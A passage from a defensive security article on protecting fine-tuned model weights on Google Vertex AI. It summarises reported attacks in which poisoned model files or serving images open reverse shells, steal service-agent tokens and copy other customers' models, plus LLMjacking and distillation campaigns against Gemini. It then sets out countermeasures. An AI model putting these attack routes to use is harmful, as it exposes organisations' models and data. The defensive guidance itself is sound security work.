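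A poisoned production model would still expose the eight others in its project. Averaged over all twelve models, the number exposed falls from 11 to (9 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 6.5. That average understates the benefit, because a model someone downloaded last week is more likely to be malicious than one the company has vetted and used for a year. A model valuable enough to justify its own project would share it with no other model that could expose it.

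All of this assumes that Google gives each customer project its own tenant projects. Unit 42 describes the tuning tenant project as "dedicated to the source project", but Google's general definition mentions only a single "consumer", which leaves some doubt about whether two projects owned by one company count as one consumer or two. The published attacks copied models within one tenant project, and neither ModeLeak nor Hadad reports reaching models deployed from another customer project. A company with a lot at stake should ask Google to confirm the separation in writing.

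Separate projects require duplicate permissions, budgets and sometimes data, and the separation fails if someone reconnects them for convenience. If the trial project's service agent can read a production bucket, a malicious training job in the trial project can read it too. The production project can fetch an approved model without giving the trial project any access to production, because Google Cloud lets a copy request use a service account belonging to the destination project.

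### 3. Vet the whole package, including the serving image

A team has to examine both the model files and the container image that serves them, because ModeLeak's hostile code was in the image and Hadad's was in the model files.

Many models in public repositories deserve examination. In April 2025 Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, and the security company Protect AI reported on scans of 1.41 million model repositories. The scanner flagged about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4% if each model is one repository. The share of models built to attack anyone is much lower, since the scanner also flags risky code that authors included for innocent reasons. But false alarms are still a problem, because a reviewer who has dismissed fifty of them is likely to dismiss the next warning too.

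A familiar name isn't enough reason to trust a model, as Unit 42 showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* in September 2025. Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's name and the model's name. After an author deleted an account, someone else could register the author's name and publish a different model at the same address. Unit 42 did this with a model that Vertex AI still offered for deployment, and got a reverse shell on the endpoint. Google responded by scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer existed and blocking their deployment. Customers who fetch models themselves can avoid the problem by recording the exact version they reviewed and keeping their own copy.

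Reviewers should likewise approve an image by its digest, an identifier calculated from the image's contents that changes if they do. A label such as `latest` can later point to a different image.

The team would be even safer discarding the supplied image and taking only the weights, in a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and can't run code when loaded. It can then serve the weights from an image it built itself. Some models depend on custom code and won't work this way, so those are the ones to keep in the separate project longest.

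An image built in-house can still contain malware from third-party software. In a May 2026 threat report, Google Cloud described how a criminal group called TeamPCP used popular software projects to plant a credential-stealing program. The projects included LiteLLM, which connects applications to different language models, and Trivy, a scanner that many teams use to check container images. Vetting therefore only lowers the odds of running hostile code, so accounts with narrow permissions (step 4) and network restrictions (step 6) have to limit what such code can reach.

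### 4. Give training and serving their own narrow accounts

A customer can replace both of the default identities used in ModeLeak by naming its own service account when it starts a training job or deploys a custom-trained model. Google Cloud says the chosen account overrides the default access for that job or deployment. A job that trains a fraud detector, for example, could then read only one table of transactions. If the override works as described, code in a poisoned model would get a token that can't open other models' buckets, though neither of Unit 42's reports describes testing the attack on a container set up this way.

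Every container needs an account with narrow permissions, even the one serving the least important model, because an account limits only what its own container can read. It doesn't stop other containers from reading that container's model. If eleven of the twelve models have narrow accounts and the last runs under the default account, malicious code in the last container could presumably still read the other eleven models.

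Training jobs leave a larger security gap because whoever starts the job chooses the account, and Vertex AI uses the Custom Code Service Agent if they leave the field blank. An account with few permissions therefore helps when an honest employee's job loads a poisoned library, but a dishonest employee can leave the field blank. To stop that person, the company has to withhold the permission to create jobs or reduce the service agent's access to the project. Reducing that access will break any job that relied on it. Google Cloud also warns that adjusting service agents may not give fine enough control and has no effect on prediction containers.

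Google documents several further limits:

- Batch inference, which runs a model over a stored dataset instead of answering live requests, still uses Google's service agent to reach BigQuery and Cloud Storage, even when the customer has configured its own account.
- Vertex AI always pulls container images with the default account, so a custom account can't narrow that access.
- A project can use at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service, such as inference. A project with more models than that has to share accounts or split up.
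- Before an account can serve predictions, the customer must grant the Vertex AI service agent the Service Account Admin role on it.

The last requirement's risk is limited because the grant covers only that one account, not the whole project. But the role lets its holder change who may use the account, so someone who took over Google's service agent could give themselves access to it. A prediction account should therefore be used only for predictions.

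### 5. Name the staging bucket and update the SDK

The 2026 upload attack relied on a predictable bucket name. To block it, Hadad recommends using SDK version 1.148.0 or later and setting the `staging_bucket` parameter to a Cloud Storage location whenever the model files aren't already in Cloud Storage.

Updating and naming a bucket each defeat the attack as Hadad described it, but it makes sense to do both. The update protects people who forget to name a bucket, and naming one protects old notebooks that nobody has updated. After all the programs have been found, fixing each one takes minutes.

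Even if a company specifies its own staging bucket, anyone with write access to that bucket could try to swap a model just after its upload, as Hadad's script did. By default, that includes anyone who has taken the Custom Code Service Agent's token. Few accounts should have write access, and the team should compare the registered file with the one it approved before deploying the model.

### 6. Restrict outbound traffic and watch the logs

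ModeLeak's reverse shells and Hadad's token theft both needed a connection from the container to the attacker's computer. Where Vertex AI lets customers route a container's traffic through their own network, blocking unknown destinations would prevent that connection. It will also break jobs that download packages or data from the internet, so customers have to keep approved copies inside their network.

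Google's VPC Service Controls set a perimeter around chosen projects and block requests to Google's data services that cross it. An attacker who copied a training job's token and used it outside the perimeter could not open the customer's buckets. The perimeter protects less against an attacker who runs commands through a shell inside the container, because those requests come from the same place as legitimate ones. The customer also writes rules for its own projects, whereas the models copied in ModeLeak were in buckets that Google owns.

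Monitoring would also miss part of the attack. Google Cloud doesn't log most reads of stored data unless the customer turns on Data Access audit logs, with BigQuery as the main exception. Those logs could show the Custom Code Service Agent reading buckets that no training job should need. They could probably also show the prediction account listing the customer's BigQuery datasets, as happened in Hadad's test, and the customer could set an alert for the account's distinctive name, `custom-online-prediction`. But reads of model files and images inside the tenant project wouldn't appear in the customer's logs, because they don't touch the customer's resources. Hadad could read the tenant project's logs with the stolen token, so an intruder could see more of what happens there than the models' owner can.

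### 7. Plan for a theft that can't be undone

Revoking a credential stops further copying but doesn't recover weights already taken. The company should therefore decide in advance what it would do if each model were stolen. It should start by recording each model's base model, its training data and the other models deployed beside it. After an incident, the company would need this record to work out what the thief could have reached.

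If a fraud detector is stolen, the company needs to act quickly because criminals can test transactions against their copy until one passes. It would need to retrain the detector with different signals, and perhaps add checks outside the model. If the stolen model is an adapter trained on customer records, the company urgently needs to find out whether it has to notify those customers. Removing names, account numbers and repeated records before tuning can reduce the harm from such a theft, but it may make the model less accurate. The company also needs to replace any passwords or keys stored in a container image, since the ModeLeak flaws let attackers copy images as well as weights.

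The customer can't retrieve the tenant project's access records itself, so the response should include asking Google for them. It helps to establish before an incident whether Google would supply them, and how quickly.

### What thieves have taken so far

Criminals have mostly wanted computing time. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. It describes intruders who use stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organizations.

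*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an intruder who made over 500,000 calls to language models in less than eight hours, and a reselling service that pushed almost $1 million of costs onto a victim while charging its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. It also reports that in several cases the victim had never switched on the language-model services that the intruders used. These thieves wanted commercial models that anyone can rent, so a victim with no models of its own was just as useful to them.

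The report recommends strong authentication and searching for keys left in public code, which make any intrusion harder. It also recommends spending caps and usage quotas, but these would not stop attackers from copying model weights, because copying a file costs almost nothing.

Other incidents come closer to model theft. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that TeamPCP stole credentials for AI services and "proprietary AI data", but does not specify whether the data included weights. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in October 2026. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), intruders stole customers' secrets in the first and reached datasets and "other AI-related data" in the second. It is unclear whether that data included tuned weights.

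Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) says that Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 from the government-backed and influence-operation groups it tracks. But Google stopped frequent distillation attempts by companies and researchers, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. The report names a model tuned for financial analysis as a plausible future target, and Google Cloud expects the practice to spread to other businesses that open their models to customers. Identity controls do little to prevent distillation because the copier can be a paying user, so the owner has to limit and monitor how many questions each user sends.

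None of these accounts confirms that anyone has stolen a customer's fine-tuned weights from Vertex AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying an adapter leaves the original in place and may not appear in any log the customer can read, whereas stolen computing time shows up on a bill within hours. A company whose tuned model is a minor convenience can reasonably stop after the cheaper steps. If the model holds medical records or decides which payments to block, the lack of known cases is a poor reason to skip the rest.

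### What carries over from protecting frontier models

Advice on protecting the weights of the most powerful models assumes an attacker with more money and patience. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the usual starting point, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Several of its basic recommendations suit a cloud customer well: keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them, and hardening the software that has access. On Vertex AI, the easiest way to keep fewer copies is to delete old deployments, since each deployment puts another copy in a tenant project.

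AI laboratories have since put some of this into practice. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, which it said included requiring a second person's approval for sensitive access and limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. A Google Cloud customer can copy the approval rule by having one person propose a deployment and another carry it out.

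The speed limit works badly for adapters because they are small. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of frontier weights would take about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice, while copying the illustrative 26-megabyte adapter from earlier would take three and a half minutes. A limit slow enough to protect the adapter would also severely slow the model's ordinary traffic, so the adapter's owner has to stop attackers from reading the file.

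Protecting fine-tuned models on Vertex AI depends largely on Google. Only Google can give each deployment a default identity that can read only that deployment's files, or show customers who has opened their models inside a tenant project. It alone controls the machines and the base weights that make a Gemini adapter useful. Customers can't build these protections themselves, but they can ask for them when they negotiate a contract.
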